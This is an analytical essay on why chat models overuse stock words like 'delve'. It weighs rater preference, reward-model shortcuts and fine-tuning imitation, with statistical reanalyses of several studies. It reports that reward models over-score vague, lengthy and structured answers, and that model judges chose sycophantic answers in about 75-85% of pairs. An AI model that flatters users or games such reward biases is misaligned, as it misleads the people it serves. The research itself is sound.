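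The "LHF-Score" measures every difference between Instruct and Base, including the effects of supervised fine-tuning, so its name assumes part of the conclusion. Juzek and Ward argue that none of the other differences is known to cause overuse. The rating experiment was meant to connect human feedback to the overuse by showing that people prefer text with high-scoring words.

To make the pairs, they reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 focal words, which left 8,710. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then chose the 30 length-matched pairs with the largest score differences. The word-rich versions averaged 7.2 and the others 1.7.

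Discarding the focal words kept participants from recognising "delve", but it also removed "intricate" and "underscore", so the experiment tested less notorious stock words. Llama Instruct wrote both versions in each pair separately from the same keywords. This imitates preference learning reasonably well, but it is a less controlled test of words because the versions can also differ in clarity, emphasis and sentence structure. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern in these differences, though they do not rule one out.

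Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, this time from countries of the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because developers often hire raters there. Each participant saw up to 20 test pairs, with the left and right positions shuffled. The researchers then excluded 187 people, most for failing attention checks and some for clicking faster than anyone could read. That left 4,039 ratings, at least 125 for every pair. The exclusions are good practice, but they may have worked against the hypothesis. If hurried raters judge by vocabulary because they have no time to judge by content, the exclusions probably removed the people who would show this most clearly.

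### How strong the result is

Participants chose the version with more of the stock words in 52.4% of ratings, or about 2,117 times to 1,922. A chi-square test comparing these counts with an even split gives a statistic of 9.4 and a p-value below 0.01. Juzek and Ward conclude that participants "systematically and significantly" prefer the words.

The chi-square test assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent, but they came from 213 people, who gave about 19 ratings each, and they all concerned the same 30 pairs. If one version of a pair explained its subject better, the roughly 135 participants who rated that pair would tend to prefer it for that reason, and the test would count their choices as 135 separate pieces of evidence about vocabulary.

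Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which is appropriate because it estimates the average preference while allowing for differences between participants and between pairs. They report an intercept of 0.524 with z = 33.2. The intercept equals the share of choices that went to the word-rich version, which implies that the model coded that choice as 1 and the other as 0. Indifference would therefore be 0.5, and zero would mean that nobody ever chose the word-rich version. Because z is the estimate divided by its standard error, its very large value is evidence that the share differs from zero, not that it differs from 0.5.

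The published figures are enough to redo the test:

standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.0158

z against 0.5 = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 55.5%. Based on the published numbers rather than a reanalysis of the ratings, the later experiment does not establish a general preference for the words. The earlier experiment did not have this problem because its model compared the test pairs with distractors, a baseline the later experiment lacked.

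Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between pairs. The true preference had a standard deviation across pairs of nearly 8 percentage points, over three times the average effect, although Juzek and Ward call the corresponding variance of 0.006 low. With only 30 pairs, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Adding pairs would reduce this error, while adding raters would hardly change it. If the true preference is 52.4% and new pairs vary as much as these did, a study would need around 110 pairs, with the same number of ratings per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

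The chi-square test is suited to the narrower question of whether people preferred these 30 word-rich texts as a group, if we ignore that each person rated many of them. They probably did, slightly. Inferring a preference for the words themselves requires treating the pairs as a sample of the many that could have been written. The interval is also wide if the aim is to explain overuse. With β at 0.05, its lower end would make the favoured version somewhat rarer at the optimum, while its upper end would multiply that version's odds by about 80.

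Participants chose the word-rich version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% for the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they ask for more data before anyone relies on it. The overall average of 52.4% implies that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained the word. The scoring partly explains this large share. One use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a word-rich version, so choosing the pairs with the largest differences favoured pairs with "nuanced" in them. That score depends on one or two occurrences in Base's output, and it would have been about 2.7 if Base had used the word three times as often.

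Leaving these pairs out strengthens the case for a preference. Assuming the same variation between pairs, 54.5% over 22 pairs is about 2.4 standard errors above one half. But the reason for leaving them out emerged only from the results, so this figure cannot be treated as an ordinary significance test.

The word "nuanced" is an awkward exception for the theory because its frequency rose most between Base and Instruct. If raters caused that rise, people in a similar position should like the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that it may have stood out to participants, as "delve" seems to have done. This is plausible, because participants recruited after 2023 may well have read thousands of AI-written paragraphs, while the people who rated answers for the early assistants had not. An experiment run now could therefore miss a preference that those early raters had. But almost any negative result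 could be explained away like this, so ratings dated before ChatGPT's release would be better evidence than ratings from new recruits.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters could also shape vocabulary without caring about any particular word. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar and predictable, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias, and they cite well-known findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, for example, and to judge a statement truer when it is easy to read. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. The reward for an answer y then has two main parts:

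r(y) = quality(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The paper's formula also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation ahead in typicality was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for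 correctness statistically, the estimates were a little lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

This result is much firmer statistically than the 52.4% figure, but it is a correlation. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may well be easier for a base model to predict. Length could also matter, because the later words of a long answer have more context to predict them from, which raises the average probability, and raters may like long answers for other reasons.

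Zhang and colleagues examined four more preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was more probable under the base models in 54% to 62% of pairs. These datasets had no separate correctness ratings to control for, and not all the judges were people. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 ratings, and another dataset combined human and machine labels.

The effect on training follows in one step from the formula for the optimum, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The typicality term contributes

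exp(α × log π_ref(y) / β) = π_ref(y)^(α/β)

and multiplying this by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, training therefore raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them to add up to one. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the power is 4. If two wordings start at 60% and 40%, their odds are 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the fourth power gives about 5.1, so the wordings end at about 84% and 16%. Zhang and colleagues use this sharpening to explain *mode collapse*, the tendency of assistants to give nearly the same answer repeatedly. When asked for a joke about cars five times, one model told the same joke about a flat tire each time.

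It would be wrong, though, to put the measured α of 0.57 straight into this formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, changing one wording affects the average by only a two-hundredth of its effect on the total. If raters really respond to the average, the power for answers of equal length is

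1 + α / (β × number of tokens)

which is about 1.03 for 200 tokens at β = 0.1. The 60/40 choice would then become 60.3/39.7. For an answer of one token, such as a single digit, the power would be 6.7 and the same choice would become about 94/6. Typicality bias may therefore be a good explanation of why assistants repeat very short answers, and a poor one of why they repeat an adjective in the middle of an essay. A lower β would strengthen the effect in both cases. For the 200-token answer to reach a power of 4, β would have to be about 0.001.

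Mode collapse is only indirect evidence about raters. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of just one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure. This suggests that much of the base model's variety survives training, but that would be equally true if something other than raters had suppressed the variety.

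Reports also differ on which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a comparison in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. In their own experiments, on survey answers and computer programs, training on more examples brought models closer to the variety of the human data. But the experiments also show that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model too repetitive or too varied, so repetition does not necessarily come from raters who prefer the familiar.

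### Whether familiarity can explain rare words

Typicality bias can only strengthen words that are already likely under the reference model. This could explain "crucial" in a phrase such as "plays a crucial role", where it may well be the most probable adjective, but not "delves". If the base model gives "examines" a probability of 20% and "delves into" 1% at some point in an abstract, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "examines". Raising the probabilities to the power of 4 makes the odds 160,000 to 1, so "delves into" would almost never appear there.

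The Llama 3.2 counts allow a rough check. On the same prompts, Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as Base. Sharpening can raise a word's probability at any place to at most 100%, so if both models had the same places to fill, Base must have given "underscore" an average probability of at most 1/29, or 3.4%, at the places where Instruct used it. For "nuanced" the limit is about 1.2%. A word with such a low probability is seldom the most likely choice.

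Two things weaken this objection. First, sharpening can change which sentences a model writes. If it makes a model end more abstracts with a sentence on the importance of the findings, there will be more openings for "underscore", even if the word's probability within that sentence stays the same. Second, sharpening acts on whole answers, so a word gains if the text after it is predictable. Suppose one word has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation, while its rival has 60% and two equally likely continuations. At a power of 4, the first word's only phrase has a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the rival's two phrases have weights of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 each. The word that was less likely is now chosen 61% of the time. This favours set phrases over words with many possible continuations, which fits the phrase-like character of much stock vocabulary, but it still cannot do much for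 a word that starts at 1%.

The choice of starting model matters as well. In the derivation, π_ref stands both for the base model that measures familiarity and for the model from which preference learning begins. In practice the second is usually a fine-tuned model. Keeping the two apart gives

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

If supervised fine-tuning had made a word common in a model's output but the word remained rare in ordinary text, raters with typicality bias (a preference for familiar text) would find it unfamiliar, and training on their ratings would make the model use it less. Typicality bias could amplify the word only if it had also become familiar to raters.

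Raters can prefer familiar text in general and still slightly prefer some less familiar words. Suppose a plain alternative to "nuanced" is twenty times as probable. In an abstract of 150 tokens, choosing "nuanced" lowers the reward by 0.57 × ln(20) / 150, or about 0.011 points. The preference that Juzek and Ward reported, if real, amounts to 0.096 points for the whole difference between two abstracts, after any such reductions.

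## The view that reward models acquire a taste raters do not share

Training can make a word more common even if raters do not care for it. If certain wording appeared slightly more often in the chosen answers in a reward model's training data, the reward model may score that wording higher everywhere, including in answers where a person would see that it adds nothing. The preference Juzek and Ward measured in people was small and uncertain, but that matters little on this view, which holds that the preference for stock vocabulary arises in the reward model.

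### How good judgements can teach a bad shortcut

A shortcut, in this sense, is a feature that predicts raters' choices without being the reason for them. A constructed example shows how one can arise. Suppose that every comparison is between a thorough answer and a shallow one, and that raters choose the thorough one 70% of the time. A phrase such as "a comprehensive overview" appears in 30% of the thorough answers and 20% of the shallow ones, and raters ignore it. In 24% of comparisons only the thorough answer contains the phrase, and in 14% only the shallow one does. In these cases, the answer with the phrase wins

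(0.24 × 0.7 + 0.14 × 0.3) / (0.24 + 0.14) = 55.3%

of the time, although it influenced nobody.

A reward model that measures thoroughness poorly will predict the raters' choices better if it treats the phrase as evidence of thoroughness, whereas one that measured thoroughness exactly would give the phrase no credit, because thoroughness would already account for the choices. A reward model that had only the phrase as evidence would give it a bonus of ln(0.553/0.447), or about 0.21 points. With β at 0.1, that bonus would multiply the odds of the phrase by about 8 at the optimum of training. The language model would then also use the phrase in shallow answers, where it is not a sign of thoroughness.

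Wording that sounds comprehensive is a likely shortcut because good answers usually do cover more ground than bad ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests a second reason, that vague statements are hard to prove wrong. An answer that makes five specific claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, contains at least one error about 23% of the time, while an answer that only mentions "many factors" contains none. If raters notice errors more reliably than emptiness, they will choose the vague answer more often than it deserves. Pooling the choices of raters who disagree can also favour inoffensive wording, but a shortcut can arise even when all the raters agree.

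Neither reason is conclusive, because models can also use specific detail as a shortcut for judging quality. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) examined the mistakes of language models used as judges and found that they tended to favor answers with citations, numbers and complex terminology even when those answers were wrong. Park and colleagues call this concreteness bias. Whether a reward model scores vague or specific wording too highly therefore has to be measured.

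### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured it for five features that are common in the output of language models:

- length, meaning extra words without extra information
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon, meaning unnecessary technical terms
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones

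The study used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, because GPT-4o also makes changes nobody asked for when it rewrites, such as smoothing the phrasing. Those changes would affect a comparison between the original and a rewrite, but much of their effect should cancel when both versions have been rewritten.

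The instructions for exaggerating vagueness called for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by touching briefly on many aspects of the subject. The second rewrite had to cover the most relevant aspect in more depth at roughly the same length.

For each pair i, let Δs be the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the other. Let H be 1 if most human raters chose the exaggerated version and 0 if they did not. The two measures, over N pairs, are

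skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs_i > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |1[Δs_i > 0] − H_i|

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the exaggerated version scores higher. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority choose differently. An ideal reward model would have a miscalibration of zero and the same skew as people, which need not be 50%, because people may have good reasons to like or dislike a feature.

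Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, who had to justify each choice in writing. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions required specialist knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and the rate was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the amount of a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. On the whole, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward model scored them higher.

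Three general-purpose models that developers use to compare answers (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also departed from human judgement, especially on length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. These differences matter for training because many preference labels now come from such models.

### Liking a feature and failing to dislike it

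These averages combine two features that the reward models mildly favoured with one to which they were nearly indifferent. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs and the vaguer one higher in about 61%, but the jargon version higher in 47.5%. People chose the jargon version far less often, in 20.9% of pairs, or about 19 of the 91 on which a majority formed.

The miscalibration figure for jargon supports this reading. If the reward models had decided at random, with a 47.5% chance of picking jargon each time, they would have disagreed with the human majority in

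0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5%

of pairs. Their actual rate was slightly above 50%, so their choices contained essentially no information about which jargon people would accept. The reward models had not acquired a taste for jargon. They lacked the distaste for it that people have.

The difference matters because training may not spread a habit that the reward model merely fails to penalise, as the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues suggest. The results for length and vagueness are therefore better evidence for this account of stock vocabulary than the result for jargon.

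Skew also does not measure the size of the effect, because it counts only which version scored higher. In a closely matched pair, even a bonus of 0.01 could decide the result. A skew of 61% could therefore reflect a large or a trivial reward for vagueness, and it cannot be used to derive the bonus δ in exp(δ/β).

The human figures also have limits. The published agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about a third of the jargon pairs. With so much disagreement, the majority choice depends partly on which three people were asked, and even an excellent reward model would contradict it fairly often. The jargon test also compared a technical rewrite with one that had to use simple language a non-expert could easily understand, rather than with ordinary prose. People may therefore have been choosing an unusually clear text as much as rejecting a technical one.

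Vagueness is the feature closest to stock vocabulary, but it has the weakest evidence about human preferences. Three researchers who were looking for a bias toward vague answers judged those answers to be worse. They were probably right about technical research questions, where readers need details, but readers with a casual question might well prefer a broad overview.

The one vague answer printed in the paper raises another difficulty. The question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarification questions. The answer first calls the subject "a multifaceted research area", then lists eight topics, including "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little about any of them, and ends with "a wide range of methodologies". The specific version discusses particular kinds of model in continuous prose. Most of the human raters chose it, but the vague version scored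 higher.

Readers associate this sort of writing with chat assistants. But the vague version is also a list, which could explain part of its advantage, since the same reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure. The pair also doesn't isolate stock vocabulary, because GPT-4o wrote both versions, and the specific one also uses stock phrases such as "significant advancement" and "remarkable ability".

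### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these scores in a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time, and the figure was 65.5% when only one was formatted as a list. The researchers describe these as human choices that gave the reward models a chance to learn shortcuts.

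Humans made fewer than half of the choices. The pairs come from a collection by the company Skywork AI, and *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of the labels in each part.

| Who or what supplied the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

The version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used omits about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs, which raises the human share to about 18%.

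Even that is probably too high. Liu and colleagues built 6,709 of the pairs listed as human from a safety dataset by applying a rule. Refusing counted as the better response to a harmful request, and complying as the better response to a harmless one. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes human annotation of the test portion, but Skywork used the training portion. That leaves 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total, whose labels clearly rest on people's ratings of how helpful two answers were.

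The 54.4% figure therefore mainly reflects ArmoRM's scores. For each prompt in ArmoRM's part of the collection, a Llama model wrote five answers, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the pair. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers by a small Llama model above those by a much larger one. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores when choosing which pairs to keep. If ArmoRM also scored answers with jargon or lists too highly, every reward model trained on these labels could learn the same bias.

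This supports part of the view, since a taste that people do not share can evidently pass from one reward model to the next through labels. It weakens another part because few of the choices were human, so the study does not show how a slight imbalance in human choices became a strong preference in a reward model.

The rates for particular features don't show that pattern either. Jargon went down, from 54.4% in the training data to a skew of 47.5%. Structure rose from 65.5% to 89.5%, but the recruited raters liked the structured versions about as often as the reward models did. For vagueness, the training labels were related to the feature much as the human judgements in the test were, so they don't obviously explain the higher scores. These comparisons are rough because ordinary training pairs differ in many ways, while the test pairs differ mainly in one.

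The GPT-4 pairs may be another source of the scores for vagueness. They come from OffsetBias, a dataset that Park and colleagues built to make judges less easily swayed by style. In these pairs the rejected answer reads well but contains an error or answers a different question, and in 3,062 of them the method tends to make the rejected answer more concrete than the chosen one. A reward model trained on such examples might learn to distrust specific detail in general, which would raise the relative scores of vague answers. This is a guess, but retraining a reward model without those pairs would test it.

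### Removing the taste with new examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. Each new pair taught the reward model that the originally chosen answer was still better than the rejected one with its added feature, such as jargon or vagueness. They made 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples so that the new data would not be too unusual.

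| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The correction worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, sycophancy and structure, the change in miscalibration could be due to chance. Miscalibration on sycophancy and structure may have got slightly worse because the reward models had not favoured them more than people did, so there was nothing to correct. Performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. When the researchers trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, the skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%.

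A few hundred examples are enough to change how a reward model scores a style. This is encouraging for developers, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Training a reward model to reject vague answers would lower their scores whether the original scores came from labels, the network it was trained from, or something else. The test was also easy, because the same model followed the same rewriting instructions to produce both the new training examples and the test pairs.

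More recent methods try to correct reward models with less retraining or without a fixed list of faults. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose what a reward model is responding to, then uses the proposals that seem unrelated to quality to make new pairs similar to those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

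### Scoring every word as a complete answer

None of this work concerns individual words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

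The rankings differed considerably, even between two reward models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores went to words for rape and murder, "Hitler", and slurs. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals".

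Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups score badly because they appear so often in the rejected answers of safety training data. If so, the reward model has learned a shortcut that lowers the score of individual words based on the answers they usually appear in. "Crucial" could similarly gain points if it appears often in preferred answers.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It covers over 7,000 people, objects and ideas. They had the reward models rank the same items and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models would put a random pair of items in the same order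 about 78% of the time, compared with about 65% for a reward model and the website's visitors.

Visitors and reward models ranked some items very differently. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the average rank across reward models was 6,591st. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Some difference between visitors and reward models is to be expected, because the site's visitors do not represent the public and they saw pictures with the items. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to explain this way, and it is consistent with favourite words varying between developers.

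The scores also depended on the wording of the question, though replacing "greatest" with "best" changed little. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, and the scores separated negative words more finely than positive ones. But the ranking for "worst" was not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best", since a few answers, including "sonder", "impossible" and "depends", scored well on both questions. An automated search for high-scoring longer answers also found text stressing that the question is subjective. A non-committal answer can apparently score well on opposite questions, which gives some support to the idea that reward models favour wording nobody could object to.

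Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten reward models on "best", eight on "greatest" and seven on "worst". Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which could explain part of the pattern. After Christian and colleagues controlled for this, the relationship remained in two models on "best", five on "greatest" and eight on "worst". This preference for common words resembles typicality bias in raters, and neither can explain why a model would favor a rare word such as "delves".

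### What reward models inherit

A reward model begins as a language model, so it already has tendencies before it learns from any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues show that some of a reward model's preferences among words come from that starting point. Reward models built on Llama scored words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words differed in the same way, even before any fine-tuning.

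They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With the Skywork data it never closed. Across the experiments, it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. For Qwen, a third model family, a gap remained even with that much data.

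Two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested belong to a series called GRM. According to the 2026 paper, GRM reward models were trained on 632,000 preference pairs in addition to Skywork's and still showed a large gap. A sample of Skywork pairs therefore covers only a small part of those two models' training data, and their scores may also depend partly on the language models they were built from.

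A reward model could also inherit a preference for stock vocabulary from the language model it is built on, independently of the preference labels. Skywork built its reward models from instruct versions of Llama and Gemma. If an instruct model already assigns unusually high probability to "crucial" or "underscore", a reward model built on it may score those words higher from the start, and preference training may not remove the difference. The experiments do not test this. They measure words for values and look for differences between model families, so a preference shared by Llama and Gemma would not show up. Inheritance would explain how the words persist from one generation of models to the next, but not how they first became common.

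### The missing test on single words

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, provide something that skew does not, which is an estimate of how many points a feature is worth. They had GPT-4 label each answer in a large preference dataset from Anthropic for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the regression

r(answer) = α + Σ β_k × feature_k + error

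where α is a separate constant for each pair of answers, feature_k is 1 if the answer has feature k and 0 if it does not, and β_k is the number of points associated with that feature when the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues call β_k the *feature imprint*. It is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

The study compared two reward models, one trained on Anthropic's data along with other datasets and one trained only on those other datasets. Including Anthropic's data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an extra 0.81 points would correspond to winning about 69% of comparisons, so eloquence still counted for a good deal. But adding human judgements here reduced the reward for style, which one would not expect if preference training always strengthened such shortcuts.

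The reward model still contradicted the human label in 26% of pairs. Many of those labels may be doubtful, since GPT-4 agreed with people on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both with and without Anthropic's data. Alternatively, GPT-4 and the reward model may share preferences that people do not have. The imprint is also a correlation, and eloquent answers may be better in ways that the 19 labels do not cover. "Eloquence" is also a much broader category than any single word.

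He and colleagues test causes more directly. Their system proposes a feature that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. It then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, to see whether the scores move as predicted. The features it finds include cues that make an answer look more complete, professional or credible, which fits the idea that reward models favour comprehensive-sounding wording. But these features are whole behaviours rather than particular words, and the predictions often fail, so a plausible explanation of what a reward model rewards is not enough. On a reward model from the newer series that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced, their most successful explainer predicted both changes correctly only 41% of the time.

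All these studies measure styles, broad features or one-word answers, not whether "delve" or "underscore" raises the score of an ordinary answer. Juzek and Ward have evidence on individual words, but it comes from the output of language models and the choices of human participants, not from reward-model scores. A brief search found no study that swaps single words in full answers and compares the scores, though one may exist.

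Such a test would take little compute on open reward models. Researchers could take several thousand ordinary answers, replace "important" with "crucial" or "examines" with "delves into" wherever the sentence allows it, and record the change in score. The average change would estimate δ, the bonus for the word. Swapping in equally rare synonyms that assistants do not overuse would help separate a reward for stock vocabulary from a general effect of word frequency. Human raters could judge the same answers, although detecting a difference of a few percentage points would require a great many ratings.

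A positive result would be strong evidence that the reward model contributes to the overuse, but a negative result would not rule that out, because a word can also spread because it occurs alongside other features that earn a reward.

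## The view that supervised fine-tuning supplies the words

The third account holds that the model learns the words in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from example answers, many of them written by earlier AI assistants. The model therefore already uses the words before any two answers are compared, which is where the accounts based on raters and reward models begin. On this view, preference learning at most keeps or strengthens the habit.

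Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, learned directly from text written by other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the family's Think branch learned from about 2.3 million reasoning transcripts by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct branch then learned from 2.2 million examples from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 could therefore pick up the stock vocabulary of OpenAI's models even though OpenAI's raters and reward models never judged its answers. If many developers train on text from the same few assistants, that would also explain why competing products share so much vocabulary.

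Imitation also accounts for rare words better than preference learning. Preference learning multiplies a word's existing odds, so it adds little to the frequency of a word the model almost never writes. Imitation moves the word's frequency toward its frequency in the examples, however low it was before.

If fine-tuning examples had already made a word more common, a rater preference too weak to create a stock word by itself could still be enough to make it one. "Delves" was about 610 times as common in ChatGPT-3.5's writing as in PubMed abstracts. At the optimum of preference learning with β at 0.1, a factor of 610 requires a reward gap of 0.64, which means that raters choose the version with the word 65% of the time. If fine-tuning had already made the word 100 times as common, the remaining factor of 6.1 would require only a 54.5% preference, or 52.3% with β at 0.05. The factor of 100 is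 only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published its fine-tuning examples.

Copying from earlier assistants cannot explain how the first assistants got their stock words. Either the people who wrote their examples used these words unusually often, or the words became more common during preference learning and then passed to the next generation through its training examples. The second route exists, since OpenAI has reported a case in which outputs that a reward had favoured went back into its fine-tuning data. A model can therefore learn its stock words from SFT even though raters or a reward model made them common one generation earlier. Evidence about a single model's training can show at which stage that model acquired a word, but not at which stage the word first became common.

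### The lighthouse stories

The most detailed attempt to trace a verbal habit to training data concerns fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five bare story prompts, such as "Write a story", running each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% had a "keeper" and 26.5% had a character named Elias. At least one of 11 core words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

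Olmo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could count the same words there. They trained a classifier to pick out fiction and compared the words' rates with those in 2,700 English-language novels from 2007 to 2021.

| Occurrences per million words | Novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Stories in its later training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
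| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The SFT account fits names such as "Elara" fairly well, but it fits "lighthouse" and "keeper" less well. "Elara" was 90 times as common in the later training stories as in the pretraining fiction, so Olmo 3 had plenty of opportunity to learn the name after pretraining. "Lighthouse" was only about twice as common in the later stories, and "keeper" was less common there than in the pretraining fiction. Yet in the models' own stories, "lighthouse" was about 300 times as common as in the later training data.

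The later training data contained 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 had at least one core word. The breakdown by stage covers nearly all of them.

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

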